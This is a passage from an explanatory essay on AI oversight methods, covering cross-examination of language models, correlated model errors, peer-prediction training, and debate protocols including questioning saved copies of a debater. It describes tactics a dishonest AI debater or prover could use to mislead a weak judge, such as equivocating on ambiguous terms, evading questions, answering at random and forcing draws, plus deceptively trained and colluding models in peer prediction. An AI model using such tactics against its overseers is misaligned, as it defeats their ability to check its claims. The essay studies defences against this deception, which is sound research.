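With ChatGPT as both examiner and examinee and a majority vote over three examinations, cross-examination caught 76% to 84% of false claims on four sets of factual questions. Of the claims it rejected, 82% to 87% were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of false claims. The benefit of follow-up questions is less clear. When GPT-3 played both roles, leaving out follow-up questions gave worse results than the three-examination version but about the same results as a single examination with follow-ups.

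Cohen and colleagues also read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one question falsely. They suspect that in these cases the model holds many false beliefs that support one another, so the examiner has no contradiction to find. Their examiner was always the same model as the examinee or a stronger one, whereas an overseer is weaker than the model it oversees.

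Later work makes the questioning more systematic. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) introduces a system of the same name that breaks a model's explanation into short statements and turns them into yes/no questions. It pairs each question with the answer that would be consistent with the explanation. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) comes closer to the overseer's position by having a small model question a larger one. The larger model, the prover, picks an answer and supports it with three to five claims that can be checked separately. The smaller model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

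Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this way on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The system reported 77% of the answers, and 84.2% of those were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the answers it held back. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version GPT-5.4-mini reported only 43% of the answers, but 97.6% of those were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder and broader test, the answers that weaker verifiers accepted were sometimes no more likely to be right than the ones they rejected, or even less likely. Sedoc and colleagues conclude that the verifier must know enough about the subject to recognise a bad argument. Questioning can help a weak overseer check more than she otherwise could, but not in subjects where she can't follow the answers.

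The prover in these runs was also trying to answer correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that model-based checkers often favour an answer because of its length or position, which a dishonest prover could exploit even if the checker does well on average. Its simulations therefore include provers instructed to defend a wrong answer.

### Errors that a model repeats

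Many error-detection methods put the same question to a model several times and flag the answer if it varies. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that this test misses. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's default answer was wrong and 15 further random samples all meant the same thing. In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so, and therefore made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

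Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods distinguished wrong answers from right ones. They scored each method by how often it rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 50%. A method based on variation between samples scored 82% to 92% on errors that varied, but only 36% to 54% on self-consistent errors. Probes that read the model's internal activations did better, though they were also less accurate on self-consistent errors. A second probe, which read the activations of a different model as it processed the same answer, recovered part of the lost accuracy.

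*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) offers an explanation. An unsure model may guess differently each time, but one that has absorbed a common myth from its training data will repeat it however the user phrases the question. Questions about other subjects could still expose the myth, as the question about Hymenaeus did, but only if the model's beliefs about those subjects are correct.

### Errors that models share

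Overseers often ask a second model for this reason, and this helps more when the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often than others, but so did accurate models from different companies.

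A second model can catch many of the first one's errors and still tend to give the same wrong answer when it is wrong too. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That figure includes questions that Llama got right, whereas Kim and colleagues, who seem to have found the opposite, counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also let the models answer in their own words, which made many more different wrong answers possible.

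Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but an overseer without the answers would not have known which model that was.

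Models also make correlated errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

The strength of agreement between two models as evidence depends on whether their errors are correlated. Suppose each model answers 80% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of the questions, and their shared answer is correct in 94% of those cases (64/68).

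Now suppose that their errors have a correlation of 0.77. The chance that both are wrong is

0.2² + 0.77 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16.3%,

and the chance that both are right is 0.8² + 0.77 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 76.3%. They agree on 92.6% of the questions and are right on 82.4% of those. Agreement has raised the overseer's confidence from 80% to about 82%, instead of to 94%. With a correlation of 0.2 it would have risen to 90%. The 0.77 comes from errors in probabilities and not from yes/no answers, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

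An overseer who uses one model to grade others faces the same problem. Kim and colleagues used a model's own answers as the answer key and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. A weak overseer will usually be grading models more accurate than itself, and so will usually underrate them.

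Reviewers can also be independent in other ways. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examines whether the reviewer has seen the conversation that produced the work, whether it remembers earlier reviews, and whether it is subordinate to the model it reviews. An overseer can control these more easily than two companies' training data.

### Training for consistency

Early attempts gave little support to the idea that developers can make a model more accurate by making it more consistent. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Serious violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rule about wordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and then adjusts its answers to the probabilities that the trader would choose.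 The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and its forecasts did not reliably improve.

Unlike the previous two experiments, Dragonevskiy's 2026 experiments changed the model itself. Training with anchors made a small model far more consistent without a clear gain in accuracy. The training also worked on a second family of models, Phi-3.5, and reduced violations for a wording of negation that was not used in training. Part of the improvement came from the anchors, which alone cut negation violations by a factor of about 2.4. The training did nothing to stop the model from inventing facts.

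On a model with 7 billion parameters, violations nearly disappeared, but the model had also become almost completely certain about most claims. Confident errors can also be consistent, so Dragonevskiy counts part of this apparent coherence as a failure. Paleka and colleagues expect many different rules to be harder to satisfy without an accurate picture of the world, and they suggest having an opponent choose the checks during training.

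### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, a method from economics, doesn't require answers to match. It rewards an answer for helping to predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models:

1. Two or more models answer the same question.
2. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, the target.
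3. The expert reads a different model's answer, the source, and estimates the probability of the target again.
4. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

If the source raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, it earns ln 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the estimate to 5%, it loses about 0.69. The participants take turns as source and target. The idea is that a model that understands a problem can help the expert guess both the right answer and the mistakes others will make, but a model that doesn't understand it can't help the expert predict a better-informed answer.

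A theorem supports this when all the models have the same prior beliefs. If every other model is honest, no model can expect to gain by lying, and no other stable pattern of behaviour gives the models a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for a large enough number of models with different priors. But "honest" here means that a model reports what it believes, so models that all believe the same myth can earn the reward by repeating it.

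To test the method, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert model about one-sixtieth its size. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge did. Peer-prediction training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model, so the reward seems to have brought back knowledge that the deceptively trained model already had, rather than adding any.

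Small experts also did better than large ones at evaluation. Scores from an expert with 0.5 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, but this fell to −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. Direct grading worked better with the larger expert (0.24). Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and lowers the source's score more. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge. They recommend testing experts on questions with known answers, so an overseer would still need some of these questions.

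The theorem also covers only the case where one model lies and the others are honest. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or more were deceptive, they scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. An overseer who fills the pool with copies of one model can't count on an honest majority, because whatever leads one copy to deceive is likely to affect the others.

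## Cross-examination in debate

Debate doesn't require an honest majority, but the judge must recognise a false statement when the opposing debater exposes it. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested whether judges could do this, with people playing all the roles. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe what went wrong and how the team arrived at cross-examination.

Two people who understood physics well stood in for highly capable AI systems. One honestly defended the right answer to a question, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. The judge knew much less physics than either. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick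 the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage rather than a slight statistical edge.

In the early debates, debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. These debates were unreliable even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on each and could question the debaters. The dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions or pretend not to understand them. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the iceberg's density were uneven. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what this meant, then asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with.

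A more attentive judge might not have done better. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes compared the judge to someone listening to two physicists who each say that the other has made a mistake. A listener who doesn't understand the problem can't tell which alleged mistake to look into. The debaters know which mistake is real, so the team looked for rules that would use the debaters' knowledge.

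### Debating one step at a time

The team replaced free-form debate with rounds. At the start of each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four subclaims. The whole argument can have at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater may object to the other's subclaims, or to the way they fit together, again in at most 250 characters.
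3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. If any objection is still in dispute, the debaters pick one and hold the next round about it alone.
5. When nothing remains in dispute, or the debate reaches a limit on the number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

The judge therefore rules on one narrow claim, much as she did in the prime-counting game. The team let the dishonest debater pick the objection in step 4 so that the rules would have to work under unfavourable conditions. Both sides write at the same time because the team had noticed that setting the terms of the discussion gave a debater an advantage. A dishonest debater could divide a problem misleadingly and then make only true claims within that division.

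Concessions are hard to interpret because an honest debater may concede a bad objection. Suppose the dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning. They benefit from raising any objection that would improve that chance, however bad it is. The honest debater may concede it if disputing it seems riskier than continuing with the objection included. Barnes and colleagues told judges to treat a concession as a sign that the objection was probably sound, but were fairly sure that this instruction was wrong.

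A year later, Barnes and Christiano described several rule changes in *Debate update*. Selecting a debater at random to choose the next topic had allowed the dishonest side to return to the same question repeatedly. The new rules made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. If a win is worth 1 point and each choice deducts 0.05, an honest debater who needs four choices to reach an error still finishes with 0.8. A dishonest debater who uses choices to attack a sound argument won't find an error that earns the lost points back. Another change added a question to each round about which answer the subclaims support when taken together, since a set of true subclaims can still mislead.

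### Words with two meanings

Having to defend one step at a time made it harder to dodge objections, but it also made ambiguous words more useful to a dishonest debater. Suppose Alice, the dishonest debater, argues:

- *X* is true.
- If *X* is true, then *Y* is true.
- Therefore *Y* is true.

*X* has a weak meaning that is true but doesn't imply *Y*, and a strong meaning that implies *Y* but is false. Alice says she meant the weak one if Bob, the honest debater, objects that *X* is false, and the strong one if he objects that *X* doesn't imply *Y*. The debate follows only one of these objections, so the judge never sees her defend both steps. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

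The trick came up in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a full tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume it takes up below the waterline) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill over, because the ice may only be taking up space that the air took up before. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but its displacement doesn't increase.

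The judge can't rule against everyone who uses an ambiguous phrase, because honest debaters are also limited to 250 characters and will leave terms undefined. Bob could ask Alice what she means, but by then she knows which step he is attacking and can choose her answer to suit. He could also explain that she used the phrase differently in an earlier round. The judge must then keep two arguments in mind at once, and Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. They expected the problem to get worse with concepts less familiar than volume.

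Barnes told Filan that she first thought of making debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate began. This would have stopped Alice from changing her meaning, but it would have required far too much writing. If every claim rests on three subclaims and the debate can go six rounds deep, each debater would have to write 1,093 claims, though the debate might use only seven. Paul Christiano took the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. She suggested asking a version of the debater that didn't know what had happened later in the debate.

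### Questioning an earlier copy

Developers can do this with saved copies of an AI debater. Cross-examination works as follows:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater.
2. Later in the debate, the opponent picks the statement and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers in at most 200 characters. It knows what the debater knew when making the statement, but nothing about the later rounds.
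4. The opponent may ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to use. The copies that answer can't communicate with each other.
5. The opponent quotes the question and the answer to the judge in place of an argument.

Under this rule, a statement means what its author would have said it meant right after writing it. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes, so she spends no time on the rest of the questioning.

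Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10. There are really four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. She argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, which makes five. If Bob objects to the count for 0 to 5, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he objects to the count for 5 to 10, she lists 5 and 7. Each defence sounds right by itself, but she has counted 5 twice. Her argument has three steps, and their truth depends on whether each "between" includes 5:

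| "Between 0 and 5" includes 5 | "Between 5 and 10" includes 5 | Three primes between 0 and 5 | Two primes between 5 and 10 | The two counts add up to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True | False, 5 counts twice |
| Yes | No | True | False | True |
| No | Yes | False | True | True |
| No | No | False | False | False, 5 is missing |

Every row contains a false step, so Alice can defend her argument only by switching between rows. Bob asks a copy of Alice, saved when she gave the two counts, to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy doesn't know which count he plans to attack. It answers that the numbers must be greater than 5 and at most 10. Bob then objects to the count for 5 to 10 and quotes the answer. The judge checks the numbers from 6 to 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and rules for Bob.

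If the copy had included 5, Bob would have asked whether "between 0 and 5" includes it too. If the copy had said yes, he would have objected to the addition. If it had said no, he would have objected to the count for 0 to 5, because that range would contain only 2 and 3.

If Alice's copies answer consistently, they settle on one row of the table, and Bob can attack the false step in that row. If their answers conflict with one another or with what she says later, Bob can show the judge the conflict. In the iceberg debate, he would ask a copy whether the displacement is that of the ice alone or of the ice and air together. If the copy says the ice alone, Bob objects that more submerged ice needn't make the water spill over. If it says the ice and air together, he objects that the air escapes and doesn't sink.

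Cross-examination helps Bob reach the false step, but the judge must still recognise it as false. She can test the numbers from 6 to 10 herself, but in other subjects she may need several more rounds to reach a claim she can check. Barnes and colleagues thought the method helped in practice, but they based this on several example debates. They had given up statistical comparisons so they could try out new rules faster. They also found that cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE in the complexity-theory analogy of Irving and colleagues.

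### Answering at random

Alice might try to escape the dilemma by having her copies answer unpredictably. Suppose each copy answers "yes" with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *k* copies all answer "yes" is *p*^*k*, and the chance that they all answer "no" is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Bob therefore gets at least one of each answer with probability

1 − *p*^*k* − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If the copies effectively toss a coin, *p* is 0.5, and five questions expose a contradiction with probability 1 − 1/32 − 1/32, or about 94%. Copies that usually give the same answer are harder to catch:

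| Chance of "yes" | 5 questions | 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| 99% | 4.9% | 9.6% |

Bob would need to ask about 230 questions to have a 90% chance of catching a contradiction among copies that answer "yes" 99% of the time. But he doesn't need to catch one. If the copies nearly always answer "yes", he can choose his objection as though Alice had committed to "yes". If she then defends herself by saying "no", he needs only one "yes" from a copy to contradict her. If each copy answers "yes" with probability *p*, the chance that none of ten copies does so is one in ten billion when *p* is 0.9, and only one in 1,024 even when *p* is 0.5.

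### Refusing to answer

Alice's copies could also avoid giving a clear answer. A copy asked whether some claim *C* is true might reply that the question is badly framed. Bob can rephrase the question to address the complaint, and if the copies keep evading, he can quote their replies to the judge. Barnes and colleagues add that Alice will need specific claims to support her conclusion, and if she later relies on *C*, Bob can show that her copy declined to endorse it.

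Some questions really are badly framed. Barnes and Christiano mention the puzzle of whether "the King of France is bald" is true or false when France has no king. Partly to avoid such disputes, they changed the debates so that the two sides compare answers to a question instead of arguing over whether a claim is true. But an honest copy may still have to reject a question's wording, and the judge must be able to tell this from evasion. Barnes and colleagues accepted that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination.

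A draw may be enough for Alice, so she could try to confuse matters until the judge has no basis for a decision. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

### Versions for human debaters

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes for their experiments. In one, the debaters tell each other as much as possible about what they mean. If Alice answers a question about an earlier statement in a way that Bob didn't expect, they go back to the round in which she made the statement. She confirms her answer, and they replay the debate from there, where Bob can choose different objections. Once they complete a debate without going back, each has correctly predicted every answer that mattered, which has the same effect as both committing to their answers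 at the start. A debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back, so both must agree not to abuse the rule. The team thought this acceptable in an experiment, since AI debaters would play under the real rules.

The other version uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside, and both write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If Bob suspects that Alice has adapted an answer to suit the later debate, he can challenge it:

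1. Alice's partner reads the debate and the notes up to the original statement, and answers the same question.
2. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, without knowing who wrote which.
3. Bob's partner guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins.

If Alice has shifted her meaning, her answer should look suspiciously convenient compared with her partner's. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version when they described it, and a reader soon found a flaw. Bob's partner will guess right half the time by luck. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of persuading the judge could therefore raise that chance to at least 50% by challenging an honest answer.

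The reader proposed removing the guess. Bob would ask a yes/no question and win outright if Alice and her partner gave different answers. Another reader replied that Alice and her partner could agree to always say "yes". Bob could counter this by reversing the question at random. One of them might then be asked whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, and the other whether it excludes 5. The same remedy would work on copies of an AI debater. If Bob reverses each of five questions with probability one half, a debater that always says "yes" will contradict itself about 94% of the time, as will one that tosses a coin. Random reversal fails if the debater can recognise which questions Bob has reversed. Bob may not need it, since he can often word a question so that "yes" helps his case.

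The reader who proposed the yes/no version also pointed out a harder problem, which is that Alice could ask Bob's team something so abstruse that two honest people would probably answer it differently, such as a more sophisticated version of "If a tree falls and nobody hears it, does it make a sound?" Dishonest AI debaters could exploit the same weakness, particularly if they can ask a question many times and pick the answers they like. Suppose copies of an honest debater give the right answer 98% of the time. Asking one question ten times would then produce a contradiction 18% of the time, and asking 20 questions ten times each would produce at least one contradiction 98% of the time. The judge could demand to see how often the copies gave each answer, which would reveal a rare slip. If the copies are evenly divided, she has to decide whether the question matters to the debate, which may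 be hard in a subject she doesn't understand.

Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler use of teams. When a debater is cross-examined about a statement, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement answers instead. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean, since the teammate must rely on them.

### Training AI debaters

Cross-examination works best if Bob knows which question to ask. If an argument has only one ambiguous word, he can ask about that word, but a long argument may contain dozens. Barnes and colleagues assumed that the two debaters, as copies of one model, would know the same things, so Bob could predict how Alice's copies would answer. A reader objected that identical copies needn't have the same knowledge. For example, two copies racing to solve separate puzzles would each learn little about the other's puzzle. A reply in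 the same discussion suggested having the debaters share internal activations as well as weights, so that one model would in effect produce both sides' statements. Even then, Bob would not know what to ask if the argument were too long for either debater to check.

Training could also become unstable, because Alice wants her copies to give the answer she will need later but doesn't want Bob to predict it. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they cannot coordinate in secret. If a team settles on rock, its opponents can predict this and choose paper. If the players choose at random, teammates will choose different moves two times out of three. Barnes and colleagues therefore suspected that cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning a pair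 of strategies that neither side would gain by changing. Debaters in training might keep switching strategies and never settle on honest ones.

The judge's instructions raise a different concern about training. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest. A judge who follows this rule can accept any claim that both sides agree on, and can rule against a debater as soon as she catches it lying, without weighing the two cases as a whole. In real training, both debaters may be lying. The team argued that honesty is still the best strategy, however the judge decides debates between two liars, as long as an honest debater beats every kind of dishonest one more than half the time.

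But debaters don't begin training with the best strategy. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, a debater that lies slightly less than before may gain nothing, so training may never reach an honest strategy. A reader of the write-up suggested that the less dishonest debater would usually do better anyway, because its opponent would get caught first. Suppose the first debater lies in 30% of its claims and the second in 10%, and the judge checks one claim from each per round. She will catch only the first in 27% of rounds and only the second in 7%, so when she catches just one, it will be the first about 79% of the time. This advantage would shrink if judges overlooked lies on minor points, because a debater that gets caught will always argue that the point was minor.

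## What independent copies of a debater add in theory

Barnes and colleagues' claim that cross-examination takes debate beyond PSPACE is about how the difficulty of a problem grows with the length *n* of the question. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ has 31 digits. The claim involves four classes of problems:

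| Class | What a computer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Find the answer in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Can three colours fill this map so that neighbours always differ? |
| PSPACE | Find the answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Who wins this game of Go, with a limit on turns and perfect play? |
| NEXP | Check a proposed solution of exponential length in exponential time | Can three colours fill a map of 2ⁿ regions that a short program describes? |

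Each class contains the ones above it. Most complexity theorists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

### Why plain debate reaches PSPACE

In Irving and colleagues' analogy, a polynomial-time judge can solve problems in NP by checking a solution from Alice. If Bob can then reply, Alice needs a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob says, and each further turn adds another such layer. With a polynomial number of turns, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE.

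A computation with polynomial memory can run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but its state at any moment is short enough for the judge to read. If Alice lies about the final state, Bob can challenge her as he did in the prime-counting game. She states what the memory contained halfway through, and he picks the half that contains an error. After 100 halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

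Plain debate can only settle questions that a computer with limited memory could also settle, given enough time. Barnes and colleagues note that the computer could find the winner by playing through every possible debate one at a time, backtracking after each. It would only need enough memory for one transcript, which can't be longer than the judge can read.

### Solutions too long to write down

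Copies get around this limit because they can answer far more questions than a transcript can hold. Suppose Alice claims that three colours are enough for a map of 2¹⁰⁰ regions. She can't write out the colouring, but the judge can ask one copy of Alice for the colour of any region and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. If neither copy knows about the other question, each must answer from a colouring that Alice settled on beforehand. If three colours aren't enough, every such colouring gives some pair of neighbours the same colour. Bob names that pair, and the judge can see from two answers that Alice is wrong.

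Complexity theorists knew about this effect long before anyone proposed debate. In an interactive proof, a fast verifier questions a prover with unlimited computing power that may lie. Adi Shamir proved that one prover can convince the verifier of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that two provers who can't communicate extend this to NEXP. The verifier is like a detective who questions two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects can agree on a story in advance, but they can't coordinate changes to it once the questions begin.

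These provers cooperate with each other, so the verifier has to find the contradictions herself. If the map had only one clash among its 2¹⁰⁰ regions, random questions would almost never reveal it. The two-prover proof therefore rewrites the solution as a polynomial, which spreads any error over much of the new version so that random questions can find it. The linearity test relies on similar algebra.

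In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs fail when a computation consults a black box, such as a person's judgement, because no formula describes what happens inside the box. Debate needs no such formula, since Bob gains by pointing out the contradiction. But debate works only if Bob plays well, whereas the two-prover theorem protects the verifier even if both provers try to deceive her.

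### The Turing-machine argument

Barnes and colleagues make their argument with a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. The machine runs for 2ⁿ steps, and its state is too large for the judge to read. Alice makes a false claim about its final state.

Alice can keep her description of the halfway state vague, but in the first round Bob can still respond. The true start leads to one halfway state and Alice's false ending requires another, so the two states differ in at least one bit. Bob asks Alice for that bit and attacks the half that her answer makes false. After two rounds, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be vague. Exponentially many versions of the middle state may fit some version of the start, and exponentially many may fit some version of the end, even though none fits both. A polynomial number of questions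 is then not enough for Bob to tell which half to attack.

Copies of Alice saved at the start of the debate solve this problem:

1. Bob can ask a copy for any bit of the machine's state at any time. The answers that most copies would give form a complete record of the computation, although nobody writes it down.
2. The record ends in a false state, so it contains at least one wrong step. Bob can predict the copies' answers, so he knows where it is.
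3. Alice describes the halfway state, and Bob picks the half that contains the wrong step. They repeat this until only that step is left.
4. One step involves only a few bits, so Alice must now state them exactly. If she gives the bits in the record, the judge sees that the step breaks the machine's rules. If she changes one, Bob asks several copies for that bit and quotes an answer that contradicts her.

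The same method works when Alice must also supply an exponentially long solution, such as the colouring, because Bob can ask her copies for any part of it. Debate with cross-examination can therefore decide every problem in NEXP. But Bob must find one wrong step among 2ⁿ, and no real AI system could do that by checking them all.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed the need for an honest debater with unlimited computing power. They call their version doubly-efficient debate because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. The dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power.

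Their debates concern a computation that takes *T* steps, uses *S* memory and sometimes needs a human judgement. An oracle, a black box that answers yes/no questions of length *l*, represents these judgements. To consult it, the debaters predict what a person would say, while the judge asks a real person. Training therefore uses human time only for the judge's questions. Once the system is in use, it can run debates without people and accept Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

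A debate protocol must satisfy two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the right answer is no, Alice wins with probability at most *s* against an honest Bob, whatever she does.

Here *c* must be above ½ and *s* below it. If people always give the same answer to the same question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can make *c* equal to 1 and *s* equal to 0, so the honest debater always wins. They prove that this takes the following resources, ignoring constant factors:

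| | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Constant |
| With cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | Constant |

Without cross-examination, the judge reads the whole memory at each of about log *T* halvings, whereas with it she reads only the material that bears on one step, plus that step's location. Suppose a computation takes about a million steps, its memory holds 100,000 symbols, and each question to a person is 500 symbols long. Cross-examination then reduces the judge's work from on the order of 2,000,000 to on the order of 10,000. The number of human judgements stays the same, because the debate ends at a single step either way.

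### A small example

Suppose a company will sign a contract of eight clauses only if at most two are unclear. A person would call clauses 2, 5 and 7 unclear, so the company shouldn't sign. Alice argues that it should, and writes out the computation, marking an unclear clause with a 1:

| Clause | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a person would say | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
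| Alice's verdict | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice's running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Bob names Alice's verdict on clause 5. The judge shows that clause to a person, who calls it unclear, and Bob wins. If Alice had marked clause 5 correctly but left the running total at 1, Bob would have named the total instead, and the judge would have seen without asking anyone that 1 + 1 isn't 1. If the contract had only two unclear clauses, Alice could write a correct table, and Bob would find no error to name.

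Without cross-examination, Alice would give the totals one at a time as Bob narrowed the dispute, first after clause 4, then after clause 6, then after clause 5, and the judge would read each one. This is easy when the memory holds a single total, but in a long research task it might contain every document the system has consulted.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination to include both questioning isolated copies of a debater and having a judge read only selected parts of the transcript. The contract debate needs only the selective reading, because Alice writes the whole table before Bob objects and so can't change an entry to suit his objection. Copies are needed when the record is too long to write out, as in the Turing-machine argument.

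### Judgements that vary

People don't always agree about whether a clause is clear, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a protocol for an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. In each round, Alice states the probability that the next entry in the record is a 1. The debaters then choose the entry at random with that probability:

1. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1.
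2. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.3.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the entry is a 1. Otherwise it is a 0.

The result is uniformly random as long as one of the numbers is random and independent of the other, so a dishonest debater can't control it. If Bob thinks a probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge collects human ratings on that one question.

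Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and gives a 75% probability that a person would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

With this protocol, an honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time when the right answer is yes, and a dishonest Alice wins at most 40% of the time when it is no. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in the probabilities. If every probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" must shift by less than *K* points.

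Some ordinary tasks have a high *K*. Suppose a company signs a contract only if all 1,000 clauses pass. If each clause's chance of passing falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that the company signs falls to about 37%. The protocol saves the judge work only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

A constant number of judgements can still be very large. With *K* equal to 1, the published protocol requires the judge to estimate the disputed probability to within about 0.17 percentage points, which takes about 20 million judgements. A practical version would have to provide much less certainty or use better constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used Lean to check the theorem by computer, for a slightly different protocol with different constants.

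### How little the judge needs to read

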